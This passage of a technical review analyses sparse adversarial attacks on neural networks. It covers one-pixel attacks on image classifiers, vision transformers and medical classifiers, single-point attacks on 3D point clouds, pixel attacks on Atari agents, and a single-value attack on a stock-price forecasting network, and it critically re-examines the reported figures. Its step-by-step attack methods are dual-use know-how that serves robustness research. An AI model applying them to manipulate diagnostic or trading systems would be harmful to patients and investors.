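The third explanation is that the damaging pixels lie in regions of high saliency, where the class score is most sensitive to changes. Morshed and colleagues cite an experiment on 800 CIFAR-10 images that found a success rate of 79.3% in such regions, mostly on edges and object boundaries. Without the rate for low-saliency regions, that figure is weak evidence of how much saliency matters. Vargas and Su's successful attacks clustered near the centre of the image, where the object usually is, which also fits this explanation. But the clustering could also occur because a corner pixel falls under only four placements of a 3 × 3 filter whose centre stays within the image, while a pixel in the middle falls under nine.

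Vargas and Su also suggest that the altered pixel disturbs the saliency map itself, drawing the network away from the evidence for the correct class. They call this the conflicting saliency hypothesis but don't test it. Saliency also partly restates the problem, because saying that a network is fooled at the pixels it is most sensitive to doesn't explain why it is so sensitive to them.

Depth doesn't seem to be the cause. ResNet has many more layers than LeNet through which a disturbance could grow, but it was fooled far less often. Morshed and colleagues attribute the difference to ResNet's skip connections and LeNet's coarse receptive fields. LeNet is also much less accurate, so smaller margins could explain the difference just as well.

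### Vision transformers and CLIP

The standard vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels instead of sliding filters across it. It multiplies the 768 colour values in each patch by a matrix of learned weights to produce a token, a list of numbers that represents the patch. Attention layers then update every token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens. One changed pixel alters a single token at first, but after one attention layer it can affect all 196.

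A transformer's first step is a weighted sum, so the other 255 pixels in a patch don't dilute the change that one pixel makes to the token. This is a reason to doubt Morshed and colleagues' untested idea that mixing a pixel with the rest of its patch weakens its effect. The size of the change depends on the learned weights, as it does in a convolution. Patches might instead affect where an attack can be moved and still succeed, because adjacent pixels on either side of a patch border enter different tokens. This is also conjecture, but repeating the locality test on a transformer would show whether success drops at the borders.

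Some direct evidence exists outside the 32 studies in the review. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) tested a one-pixel attack, among many others, on ImageNet. They compared transformers with a ResNet-50 under two methods of training on unlabelled images, DINO and MoCoV3. The smaller transformers are similar in size to the ResNet, and the larger ones have about four times as many parameters.

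| Training method and network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 75.28% | 72.83% | 2.45 |
| DINO, smaller transformer | 76.95% | 75.47% | 1.48 |
| DINO, larger transformer | 77.99% | 76.67% | 1.32 |
| MoCoV3, ResNet-50 | 74.57% | 72.64% | 1.93 |
| MoCoV3, smaller transformer | 73.21% | 71.28% | 1.93 |
| MoCoV3, larger transformer | 76.66% | 74.93% | 1.73 |

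The transformers lost less accuracy than the ResNet when trained with DINO, but with MoCoV3 the smaller transformer lost exactly as much as the ResNet. If patches alone gave strong protection, the transformers should have lost less under both training methods. The drops in accuracy are all small, but they are minimum estimates. A search as short as the Torchattacks default would barely sample the 50,176 positions in a photograph of this size.

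*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) tested another transformer, trained on CIFAR-10, by changing a single colour value in each image. Accuracy fell from 97.28% to 97.23% at worst, or five images in 10,000. The test was weak because the attack used one gradient step to choose among the 150,528 colour values in an enlarged image, and moved the chosen value by at most a quarter of its range. A true one-pixel attack can change all three of a pixel's colour values across their full range and try thousands of positions.

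Older experiments that changed more pixels gave conflicting results about the robustness of transformers. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that plain transformers resisted a few-pixel attack better than hybrids with convolutional layers, based on 100 altered images. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) allowed 256 changed pixels and found transformers less robust than ResNets. The choice of attack may partly explain the conflict. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a transformer called XCiT correctly classified 40.3% of the tested ImageNet photographs after one 50-pixel attack, but only 30.5% after another. A gap of ten points is large enough to reverse many comparisons between architectures.

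*One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) describes a backdoor attack on a vision transformer. The attacker tampers with the model's training so that changing a particular pixel in any input later triggers an error. The attack therefore isn't evidence about normally trained transformers.

There is even less evidence for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Morshed and colleagues found no standardised one-pixel results for its image encoder. *XSPA* (2026) describes a sparse attack that disrupted four CLIP-style encoders, and with them image classification, captioning and question answering. The attack changes pixels along the image's two diagonals, which contain 448 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph even when they are only one pixel wide. This shows that these encoders are vulnerable to sparse changes, but not that changing one pixel would be enough.

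## Single-entry changes in medical images, 3D scans and game-playing agents

Researchers have also tried single-entry attacks on medical classifiers, networks that recognise 3D shapes and programs that play video games. They ran all these attacks digitally, by editing the numbers that go into the model.

### Breast-tissue slides

Pathologists grade tumours partly by how many cells are dividing, a process called mitosis. Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, attacked an IBM classifier that looks for mitosis in 64 × 64 colour patches of breast tissue. An entry is one pixel, which the attacker may change to any colour. The attacker sees only the classifier's score, which ranges from 0 for normal tissue to 1 for mitosis, and searches for a pixel and colour using differential evolution with 200 candidates and at most 100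 generations. The researchers attacked only patches that the classifier was sure about, scoring at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, and counted an attack as successful if the score crossed 0.5.

The reported success rates are 91% for changing the classification from mitosis to normal and 84% for the reverse. Both rates exclude searches that stopped after the first generation, which happened when the initial random pixels barely changed the score. Counting all the patches lowers the first rate to 64% and the second to almost zero.

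| Direction | Patches attacked | Searches that continued | Reported successes | Share of all patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitosis to normal | 5,343 | 3,749 | 3,407 | 64% |
| Normal to mitosis | 80,725 | 205 | 173 | 0.2% |

The 84% success rate is doubtful even for the 205 searches that continued. If 173 of them had pushed the score past 0.5, the median score after the attacks would be above 0.5, but it was 0.31. The numbers would be consistent if 173 attacks had stayed below 0.5 and only 32 had succeeded.

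The altered pixel was pure yellow in 2,214 of the attacks on mitosis patches and pure white in another 122. In the rest, it was yellow with slightly more blue. Attacks on normal patches used a wider mix of colours, most often yellow, white or black. Korpihalkola and colleagues suspect the classifier has learned to treat large dark blobs as mitosis. One bright pixel can break up a small blob, but making a large one takes more than one dark pixel.

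Alatalo, Korpihalkola and colleagues tested this in *Chromatic and spatial analysis of one-pixel attacks against an image classifier* (2021) by trying about 576 million altered versions of each of a few chosen patches. They covered every position and roughly every fifth value of each colour channel, which took five hours per patch on one graphics processor. In one mitosis patch, the best pixel lowered the score from 0.987 to 0.269, and all the pixels with any real effect lay inside the dark spot. In another, with a larger spot, the score fell only from 0.99998 to 0.99979, so that patch is very probably immune to one-pixel attacks.

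The second patch stayed correctly classified partly because its margin, ln(p/(1 − p)), started higher. It fell from about 10.8 to 8.5. The first patch's margin started at 4.4 and fell by 5.4, a loss that would still have left the second patch correctly classified.

The exact position also mattered. In 5,334 of the 5,343 searches on mitosis patches, the best pixel had an even row number and an even column number, although only a quarter of all pixels do. After checking their code for errors, Alatalo and colleagues attributed the pattern to filters that move two pixels at a time, so that a filter's most sensitive weight lands only on every second pixel. Since all eight neighbours of a pixel with even row and column numbers have an odd row or column number, the pattern is further evidence against Vargas and Su's claim that neighbouring pixels are equally vulnerable.

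A yellow pixel on reddish tissue is easy to see. In a follow-up, Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen, in *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, tried to hide it. For mitosis patches, their search minimised

0.6 × (mitosis score) + 0.4 × (colour difference)

where the colour difference measures how far the pixel is from the average of its eight neighbours. The most successful pixels were now brown, but only 10% to 20% of 1,771 mitosis patches fell below 0.5, even though the search could make more queries than before. None of 2,849 normal patches crossed 0.5. The highest score was 0.43, and most of the pixels were black ones close to other dark pixels.

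### Skin, chest, eye and ultrasound images

Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, attacked ResNet-50 networks they had trained on five sets of medical images, all resized to 224 × 224 pixels. An entry is again one pixel, which has three colour values in the skin photographs and one grey level in the other images. They used differential evolution with 100 candidates and at most 100 generations. The table shows the success rates for the four greyscale datasets.

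| Images | Healthy to diseased | Diseased to healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 64% | 0% |
| Retinal scans, three diseases | 62% | 0% to 3% |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 and pneumonia | 21% | 1.5% to 4% |
| Chest X-rays, several findings possible | 95% | 28% to 54% |

In the first three datasets, the attack rarely made a sick patient look healthy, the opposite of the result for breast tissue. A chest physician whom Tsai and colleagues interviewed considered this the only kind of error likely to affect a diagnosis, because a false alarm usually leads to further checks. The physician added that doctors look at several images of a patient and the medical records.

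Even without an attack, the pneumonia network was biased towards pneumonia. It recognised every X-ray with the disease but only 65% of the normal ones, so many normal images probably had small margins. Such bias doesn't explain the results on retinal scans, because that network recognised essentially all the normal scans and the attack still changed its classification of 62% of them.

Rates are much higher on the last dataset because the network scores each of 14 diseases separately and classifies a patient as healthy if every score is below 50%. When an X-ray shows one disease, the attacker only has to push one score below 50%.

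The attack's success rate on skin lesions ranged from 4% for ordinary moles to 80% for dermatofibroma, a benign growth. The network recognised 95% of the moles but only 35% of the dermatofibromas, so the attack did best on a class that the network had learned badly. The 80% figure is also uncertain, because the dataset has only 115 images of dermatofibroma and a fifth of the data was set aside for testing, so the 100 attacks can't all have used different test images.

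In *One Pixel Can Change the Diagnosis*, Huang, Sahel and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-50 on breast ultrasound images. A one-pixel attack changed the network's answer on 17 test images that it had classified correctly. Setting a single pixel to black, to imitate a device fault, changed it on 29. The attack could also have set a pixel to black, so its search must have missed successful changes on some of those 29 images.

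Morshed and colleagues appear to list the same experiment. They report that the attack, run with Torchattacks, lowered accuracy from 88% to 69%. If it is the same experiment, the test set had about 150 images, and the attack may have done worse than a black pixel because the library's default search is short. The network was already less certain about the images whose classification changed, which again suggests small margins.

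### Moving one point of a 3D shape

A point cloud is a list of points in 3D space, such as the output of a laser scanner. An entry here is one point, with its three coordinates counted together like a pixel's three colours. In *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (2023), Tan and Kotthaus describe a white-box attack that moves a single point. They tested it mainly on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 categories, not real scans. Each object has 1,024 points, with coordinates between −1 and 1.

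The attack works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each point contributes to the predicted class, using a method called integrated gradients. This averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies the average by the distance between them.
2. Choose the point with the largest contribution.
3. Move that point in small gradient steps that lower the score of the predicted class, and add random noise if progress stalls.
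4. Stop when the predicted class changes.

Step 1 averages gradients because a score can level off, leaving an important point with a gradient near zero. When Tan and Kotthaus chose the point by its ordinary gradient instead, the attack's success rate on the PointNet network fell from 98.7% to 82.5%.

The attack can move the point any distance. The table gives the average distance from the moved point to the nearest point of the original object, and the share of altered objects whose coordinates stayed within the normal range.

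| Network | Success rate | Distance | Within normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 98.7% | 0.85 | 41.2% |
| PointNet++ | 99.1% | 16.1 | 13.3% |
| DGCNN | 90.9% | 1.69 | 13.4% |
| PointMLP | 52.9% | 1.90 | 8.8% |

The objects fit in a cube two units wide, so on PointNet++ the point typically ended up about eight cube-widths away. Such a position is like the impossible pixel values that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan used in their first attack. The rate of nearly 100% therefore applies to an attacker who can put a point anywhere. For an attacker who must stay within the normal range, 41.2% is a better guide for PointNet, though a search designed for that limit might do better. A simple outlier filter also flagged 98.6% of the altered objects.

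PointNet++ and PointMLP are also protected because they process a random sample of the points. When the sample changed, the altered objects fooled PointNet++ only 9.4% of the time and PointMLP only 17.8%. On PointNet, the attack forced the second most likely class in 58.5% of cases, but the least likely one in only 6.3%.

PointNet is vulnerable largely because it computes features for each point separately, then combines them across points by max pooling. If the largest value of a feature is 0.8 and the moved point produces a 5, the result jumps to 5. An average over 1,024 points would rise by only about 0.004, and a median would hardly change. Tan and Kotthaus tried replacing the maximum with each of these. The attack's success rate fell to 44.8% with the average and 0.9% with the median, but accuracy on unaltered objects also fell, from 87.1% to 83.8% and 74.5% respectively.

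### One pixel on a game screen

A game-playing agent makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and a single wrong one may do little harm or may end the game. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) attacked agents trained on six Atari games with four reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn from rewards by trial and error. The agents receive the last four screens as greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels. An entry is one pixel of one screen, and the attacker may set it to any grey level.

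The attacker sees only the probability of each possible action. For each attacked frame, a genetic algorithm maximises the probability of the most likely alternative action minus that of the original action. It keeps the best two of ten candidates, and combines and randomly alters candidates to make new ones. The search stops when the action changes or after 400 queries.

The attacker also has to choose the frames. Qu and colleagues measured the agent's uncertainty by the normalised entropy of its m action probabilities:

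ζ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log m

With four actions, ζ is 1 when all are equally likely and about 0.12 when one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. The attack changes only frames in which ζ is below a threshold, which are those where the agent is confident. In Pong, the agent was most confident when the ball was close to the paddle and a mistake would cost a point, so these frames are useful targets even though a confident agent should be harder to fool.

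In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, changing one pixel per attacked frame cut the scores of all four agents by more than half. The score of the agent trained with the DQN algorithm fell from 224 to 13.7 after attacks on an average of six frames, about 1% of the 535 frames in a game. The player has five lives and loses one with each missed ball, so six well-timed mistakes can end the game. Another agent's score dropped sharply only after attacks on 27 frames.

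In most of the games, the attacker needed to change at most four pixels per frame to ruin the agent's play almost completely. Breakout was especially easy to attack. In Qbert, changing two pixels cut the DQN agent's score from 10,000 to 0.

A simulated game can pause while the attacker makes up to 400 queries for a frame, but a real-time attacker would have to finish before the next action. Qu and colleagues found that the search was much faster when it started from the pixel that had worked in the previous attacked frame, and that this pixel sometimes worked again without any new search.

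### Input size, range and number of decisions

Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of input size more cleanly in *Exploring Adversarial Examples*. They reduced the problem of finding a surgical tool's angle to black-and-white images of a line, from 16 × 16 to 80 × 80 pixels. They trained 75 small networks on every possible image until all were 100% accurate, then flipped each pixel of every image, one at a time. Every network made errors, all on lines close to the angles that separated the two classes. Most of the pixels that caused errors were away from the line, so flipping them didn't make its angle ambiguous.

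The share of flips that caused an error fell as the images grew, but the share of vulnerable images may not have fallen. If every image had one damaging pixel, 1 in 256 flips would cause an error at the smallest size and 1 in 6,400 at the largest, yet an attacker who could try every pixel would succeed on every image. Tsai and colleagues allowed about 10,000 queries for images with 50,176 positions, so their low success rates could partly reflect an incomplete search.

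The range of allowed values can matter even more. Tan and Kotthaus also ran their attack on a network that reads handwritten digits. It succeeded on 1.2% of images when the changed pixel had to be a valid grey level, and on 51.7% when it could take any value.

When a system makes many decisions, an attacker can wait for a vulnerable moment, which helps if a few mistakes can do serious damage, as in Breakout, but the attack is harder if several answers must agree. For example, if a diagnosis depended on three images and an attack succeeded on each independently 64% of the time, it would succeed on all three only 26% of the time.

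### Physical tests

The best-known physical test on traffic signs changed far more than one pixel. Tsai and colleagues recount that Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and made a classifier give a wrong answer they had chosen. The attack worked across viewing angles, distances and resolutions. Morshed and colleagues cite one-pixel attacks on traffic-sign recognition, but they say most research on one-pixel attacks is simulated and list transfer to the physical world as an open question.

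Changes in distance alone make a physical one-pixel attack difficult. A sticker that covers one pixel of a camera image at 20 metres covers about four pixels at 10 metres and a quarter of a pixel at 40 metres.

A faulty sensor could change a single pixel without any attacker, and Huang and colleagues used black pixels to imitate such faults. But many systems shrink an image before classifying it. If a program reduces a 1,024 × 1,024 X-ray to 224 × 224 by averaging, each new pixel combines about 21 old ones, so a dead pixel in the scanner would have about a twenty-first of the effect of a pixel changed after resizing.

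## The single-value attack on a stock-price series

If an input is only 30 numbers long, an attacker can change each number in turn and see which change does the most damage, without the search that a one-pixel attack needs. *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022) applies this method, which it calls the single-value attack, to a network that predicts movements in Google's share price. It compares the results with those of FGSM, the standard dense attack, on the same network.

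### The trading network

The data are daily prices of Google stock from 2006 to 2018. Gallagher and colleagues trained the network on the years 2006 to 2014 and tested it on the rest. Each input is a window of 30 consecutive daily price changes, and each entry is the difference in dollars between one day's price and the previous day's. The network outputs one score for "buy" and one for "sell", based on the price it predicts for 14 days later.

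The model is a small convolutional network whose filters slide along the series instead of across an image. The first layer has 32 filters, each covering three consecutive days, and the second has three filters of the same width. A further layer combines all the resulting numbers into 250 values, and the last layer turns these into the two scores.

Changing one entry can affect at most 15 of the second layer's 84 numbers, five in each of its three maps. But the network does not pool or average over time, and the next layer has a separate weight for every position, so the network can learn to depend heavily on one day in the window. The network that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked instead averages each of its last 128 maps over the whole series, which might dilute a change to one value.

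The 84 numbers correspond to three maps of 28 positions, but the layers as published would turn a window of 30 into three maps of 30. The listing probably contains a misprint, since the numbers would match if one of the two convolutional layers dropped a position at each end.

### Thirty trial inputs

The attack treats each window separately:

1. Run the network on the window and use backpropagation to find the gradient of the loss at each of the 30 entries.
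2. Keep only the sign of each gradient, as FGSM does.
3. Make 30 copies of the window. In the first copy, move only the first entry by ε in the direction that increases the loss. In the second copy, move only the second entry, and so on.
4. Run the network on all 30 copies and record the loss for each.
5. Keep the copy with the highest loss.

The pseudocode for the attack doesn't mention the signs of the gradients. But Gallagher and colleagues describe the attack as an adaptation of FGSM and say they computed the gradients for each window, so the natural reading is that it uses their signs.

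A window of five entries is enough to show how it works. Suppose the price changes are (2, −1, 1, 4, −3), the correct answer is "buy", and the margin of "buy" over "sell" is

m = −0.75 + 0.1x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.5 · max(0, x₃) + 0.3x₄ + 0.05x₅

The term max(0, x₃) ignores any fall in price on the third day, much as many networks replace negative numbers with zero. The margin for this window is 1.2. A common loss for two classes is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which grows as the margin shrinks and is 0.26 here. With ε = 5, the five trials give these results:

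| Entry | Original value | Slope of the margin | Trial value | New margin | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.1 | −3 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Second | −1 | −0.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Third | 1 | 0.5 | −4 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | 0.85 |
| Fifth | −3 | 0.05 | −8 | 0.95 | 0.33 |

The attack keeps the fourth trial, which has the highest loss. Its margin is below zero, so the network now outputs "sell". An attacker who chose the entry with the steepest slope would have picked the third entry. Based on the slope, lowering that entry by 5 should cut the margin by 2.5, but the margin falls by only 0.5 because it stops changing once the entry drops below zero.

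*When AI Meets Wall Street*, a recent survey by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), gets this step wrong. It says the attack changes the entry with the largest gradient, and it credits the attack to a different research group. It also says the attack needs one gradient computation plus one run of the network for each entry in the window. Those runs would be unnecessary if the entry were chosen by gradient alone.

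### Why the attack doesn't need gradients

The attack uses the gradient only to choose which way to move each entry. It picks the entry by trying all 30, so an attacker could drop the gradient and try both directions for each entry, which takes 60 runs per window. The result would be at least as damaging, because the 60 trials include the original 30, and could be more damaging, because the gradient's sign may be wrong for a change as large as ε.

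Gallagher and colleagues class their attack as white-box, and argue that malicious employees, network breaches and data theft make white-box access a realistic concern. But an attacker who tries changing the value in both directions needs only the network's scores, so the attack also works in a black-box setting.

The 60 trials may miss the most harmful single-entry change because they test only changes of exactly ε, and a smaller change may occasionally do more harm in a nonlinear network. Testing 20 sizes in each direction would take 1,200 runs, still far fewer than the roughly 40,000 in one full search by Su and colleagues.

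Gallagher and colleagues say the one-pixel attack inspired theirs, but they replaced its differential evolution with exhaustive search and fixed the size of the change. *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes nVITA, an attack on forecasting models that is closer to the one-pixel attack. It uses differential evolution, and each candidate specifies a time step, a variable and the size of the change. Xiao and colleagues warn that nVITA may need thousands of iterations.

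When the attacker may change only one value in a window of 30, trying every possible change is simpler than differential evolution and takes less computation. Each entry can move up or down by ε, so there are 60 changes to try. Moving three entries raises the count to 32,480. Differential evolution becomes useful when the attacker may change several values or each time step has many variables.

### Results beside FGSM

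Gallagher and colleagues ran FGSM with ε rising in ten equal steps from zero to 4.55, the average size of a daily price change. The network's loss on the test data rose from 4.95 to 18.72 at the highest setting. For the single-value attack they allowed a larger ε, up to 10.42 (twice the standard deviation of the daily changes), because only one entry would change. They considered this small enough for a human observer to take for a normal movement.

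The clean loss of 4.95 is very high. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which for each output is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. A network that always answered 50% would have a loss of 0.69. If 4.95 is an average over outputs, as is usual, it corresponds to a typical probability of only 0.7% for the right answer. The network must often have been confidently wrong even before the attack.

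Overfitting is a likely cause. The network has about 22,000 parameters, but nine years of trading days yield only about 2,200 training windows, and consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 values. A few very confident errors can dominate the loss, so its rise to 18.72 doesn't show how many more predictions were wrong.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is better for that. It is the correlation between the predicted and the actual classes. If "buy" is the positive class, then TP and TN are the numbers of correct "buy" and "sell" predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones:

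MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The coefficient is 1 when every prediction is right and −1 when every prediction is wrong, and its expected value is 0 when predictions are made by coin toss. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it over accuracy because accuracy can be high for a useless model when one class is more common. If the price rises in 60 windows out of 100, a model that always outputs "buy" is 60% accurate, but Chicco and Jurman assign it an MCC of 0.

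Suppose instead that a model correctly predicts 40 of the 60 rises and 25 of the 40 falls. Its accuracy is 65% and its MCC is 0.29. If an attack reduces the correct predictions to 25 rises and 15 falls, accuracy drops to 40% and the MCC to −0.20. The negative MCC means that a trader would do better to act on the opposite of the model's predictions.

Gallagher and colleagues also simulated a trader who buys and sells on the network's predictions. By both measures, the single-value attack did about half as much damage as FGSM.

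| | FGSM | Single-value attack |
|---|---|---|
| Entries changed per window | 30 | 1 |
| Change to each of those entries | 4.55 | 10.42 |
| Total change per window | 136.5 | 10.42 |
| Fall in MCC | Larger | About half as large |
| Fall in simulated profit | Larger | About half as large |

Zeng and colleagues report the single-value results in charts and give no numbers for the MCC or the profit. They put the trading losses under FGSM at about $200,000. That is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper, in which a clean network of the same design made a simulated profit of only $2,748. Either the two simulations traded on very different scales or one of the numbers is wrong.

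### What half the damage means

The single-value attack did half as much damage as FGSM while changing each window by a total of 10.42, or 7.6% of FGSM's total change. This looks very efficient, and Gallagher and colleagues call the result impressive. It has two quite different possible explanations.

The network may depend much more on some days than on others. In a linear model with 30 equal weights, the single-value attack would lower the margin by only 7.6% of the amount that FGSM would. If one day had a far larger weight than the rest, changing that day's value alone could have an effect much closer to FGSM's.

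FGSM may instead have been much stronger than it needed to be. Suppose a linear model with equal weights correctly classifies 100 windows, half with margins below 1 and half with margins between 1 and 10. If the single-value attack lowers every margin by 1, FGSM lowers every margin by about 13. The single-value attack then changes 50 answers and FGSM changes all 100, even though every day matters equally to the model.

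Running FGSM with a much smaller ε would help separate these explanations. At ε = 0.35, FGSM makes the same total change as the single-value attack, and in a linear model with equal weights it would do the same damage. If FGSM did much less damage than the single-value attack, that would mean the network depends more on some days than on others. The lowest non-zero setting Gallagher and colleagues tested, about 0.46, is close to 0.35, so their charts already contain a fairer comparison than the one they draw from the two highest settings.

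The single-value attack makes a smaller total change than FGSM, but its largest change to any one entry is 2.3 times as large. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider it meaningless to compare defences against these two different kinds of budget, and the same reasoning applies to attacks. The experiment shows that one bounded change per window can remove a substantial part of this network's predictive skill, but not whether sparse or dense changes are the greater danger to such networks.

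FGSM was also a weak baseline. Carlini and colleagues point out that its inventors never meant it as a strong test of robustness, and they recommend attacks that take many smaller steps. In the tests by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, an iterative version of FGSM cut accuracy by 56.89% on average, compared with 43.2% for FGSM itself. The single-value attack, by contrast, runs the network on 30 candidates and keeps the most damaging one. A dense attack with as many runs might have done considerably more damage, which would make the single-value attack look less effective by comparison.

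### The missing random baseline

The attack picks the most damaging entry in each window, but Gallagher and colleagues didn't test whether that entry matters much more than the others. They could have tested this by moving a randomly chosen entry by the same 10.42. If that did nearly as much harm, the network would be fragile to any large change, almost regardless of the day. Vargas and Su ran a similar check on images by moving successful colour changes to random pixels.

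Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking with random noise of the permitted size, using at least 10,000 random choices per input. This check is far easier for the single-value attack, which already computes the loss for all 30 entries. The average of those losses is the expected loss when a randomly chosen entry is moved in the gradient's direction. Gallagher and colleagues could have reported this average without running the network again.

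A second baseline would also choose the direction at random, which would be closer to an ordinary data error. The difference between the two baselines would show how much the sign of the gradient contributes.

### One stock and one network

Training the same design again can give a noticeably different network. For an experiment on corrupted training labels, Gallagher and colleagues retrained their network on clean data, and its loss was 2.65 instead of 4.95. They attribute the difference to the new random starting weights. The rise to 18.72 under FGSM is far larger than this variation, so chance in training is unlikely to explain it. But the finding that one attack does half as much damage as the other comes from a single network, and the ratio could be quite different in another.

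The damage also depends on how well the network predicts before the attack. When Gallagher and colleagues applied FGSM to the training years, which the network had learned to predict much better, the trading losses more than doubled. A network that predicts poorly has little profit to lose, so the same attack may look more or less serious depending on the stock and the period.

Later work on financial forecasting has used more data. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) trained a forecasting model on 360 stocks and compared two new attacks with five existing ones. All seven can change many prices in an input, so the comparison doesn't show whether the single-value result holds for other stocks. The review by Morshed and colleagues excludes attacks on time series. Zeng and colleagues note that the single-value attack also hasn't been tested to see whether a change chosen on one network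 fools another.

### An attacker who knows the future

To compute the loss, an attacker needs the correct label, which in this experiment depends on the price 14 days later. Nobody knows that price on the day of the trade. Gallagher and colleagues don't specify which label their attacks use, but it is presumably the true one. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking their test series without using the labels.

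The difference can be large when a network is only slightly better than chance. If it classifies 55 of 100 windows correctly, an attacker who knows the true answers can change only those 55 predictions and cut accuracy to zero. An attacker who doesn't know the answers can at best reverse every prediction, which also corrects the 45 errors, so accuracy falls only from 55% to 45%. Part of the measured fall in MCC and profit may therefore require information that no real attacker could have.

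Using the true label is still a valid way to measure a network's worst case, but a real attacker would more likely want a particular output, such as "buy" for a stock they are about to sell. Luszczynski similarly argues that just increasing a model's error gives an attacker no clear advantage, and designed the two new attacks to steer the slope of the forecast. With a small change, the single-value attack could also aim for a chosen output by keeping the trial, out of the 60, that gives that output the highest score. This requires neither gradients nor knowledge of future prices.

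*Taking over the Stock Market* (2021) describes a more demanding setting and tests it on three trading models. The attacker prepares one perturbation without knowing the target model or when the perturbation will be used, then adds it to live market data. Gallagher and colleagues instead chose a new change for each window after seeing all its values. Because the windows overlap, the changes chosen for the same day can conflict. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) identify this problem in existing attacks on forecasting models.

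## What a real time series allows an attacker to change

The single-value attack changes one number in a model's input, but that number may not be a raw measurement. Programs often subtract, rescale or average measurements before a model receives them. They also cut a series into overlapping windows, so the model receives each measurement many times. An attacker who can alter only the original record may therefore be unable to make the change the attack requires.

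### Prices and differences

Suppose a share closes at 100, 102, 101 and 104 dollars on four successive days, and the model receives the daily differences. The table shows the effect of adding 10 to one difference or to one price.

| | Prices | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 102, 101, 104 | 2, −1, 3 |
| Second difference raised by 10 | 100, 102, 111, 114 | 2, 9, 3 |
| Third price raised by 10 | 100, 102, 111, 104 | 2, 9, −7 |

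The single-value attack on Google shares changed one daily price difference by up to $10.42. Such a change shifts that day's price and every later price by the same amount. To raise only one day's price by $10, an attacker would have to change two differences, raising that day's by $10 and lowering the next day's by $10.

A window of 30 differences covers 31 prices. To change only one difference in the middle of the window, an attacker must shift all the later prices or all the earlier ones by the same amount, which means falsifying at least 15 prices. An attack with an L0 budget of 1 on the model's input can therefore need a budget of 15 on the price record.

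Falsifying a single price may do much less damage than falsifying a single difference, because raising a price increases one day's difference and decreases the next day's by the same amount. Suppose a linear model gives the first difference a weight of 0.30 and the second a weight of 0.25. Adding 10 to the first difference moves the output by 3, but adding 10 to the price moves it by only 10 × (0.30 − 0.25), or 0.5. If the second weight were −0.25, the price change would move the output by 5.5. The newest price affects only one difference until the next price arrives.

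Other kinds of preprocessing have similar effects. A seven-day moving average spreads the error from one false reading over seven inputs, adding a seventh of it to each. If a program divides every window by its largest value, raising that value shrinks all the others. An attacker who can edit the model's input directly avoids these complications, but needs access to a later stage of the system.

### One value in many windows

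A model that reads windows of length L and moves forward one step at a time receives most values L times. If L is three, Wednesday's value is last in the Monday-to-Wednesday window, second in the next window and first in the one after that. An attack that treats each window separately may raise Wednesday's value in one window and lower it in the other two, but a real record can hold only one value for Wednesday.

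An attacker who intercepts every input could supply a different value for Wednesday each time, but anyone who compared two consecutive inputs would notice. Su, Bao and Zhang also point out that repeated tampering with the same timestamp is easy to detect.

Overlapping windows also make it harder to limit the attack to one altered value per window. If the single-value attack chooses a different day in each window and all the changes go into one record, all 30 values in a window can be altered. To keep to one per window, the attacker must leave at least 30 days between changes. Each altered value then moves from the 30th position to the first as the window advances, so the same change has to be effective in all 30 positions.

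Su, Bao and Zhang call a set of changes "temporally unified" if every window that contains a timestamp t uses the same change p_t. They also limit the change to a fraction ε of the original value v_t:

|p_t| ≤ ε · |v_t|

With their setting of ε = 0.1, a reading of 50 can move by up to 5, and a reading of zero can't move at all. The attack is dense and tries to maximise the total forecasting error over all the windows, using a gradient for each timestamp:

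g_t = sum of ∂Lossᵢ/∂v_t over all windows i that contain t

Suppose three windows contain the same value and give it gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and −0.1. The sum is 0.2, so the attack raises the value, even though lowering it would do more damage in two of the three windows. The full method works as follows:

1. Apply the current changes to the series and cut it into windows.
2. Compute the gradient of each window's loss.
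3. For each timestamp, add up the gradients from all the windows that contain it.
4. Rescale these sums and add them to those from earlier rounds, which gives the search momentum.
5. Move each value by 1% of its size in the resulting direction, without exceeding the 10% limit.
6. Repeat for ten rounds in all.

The published formula multiplies each step by the value, which would reverse the step's direction when the value is negative. It should presumably use the absolute value.

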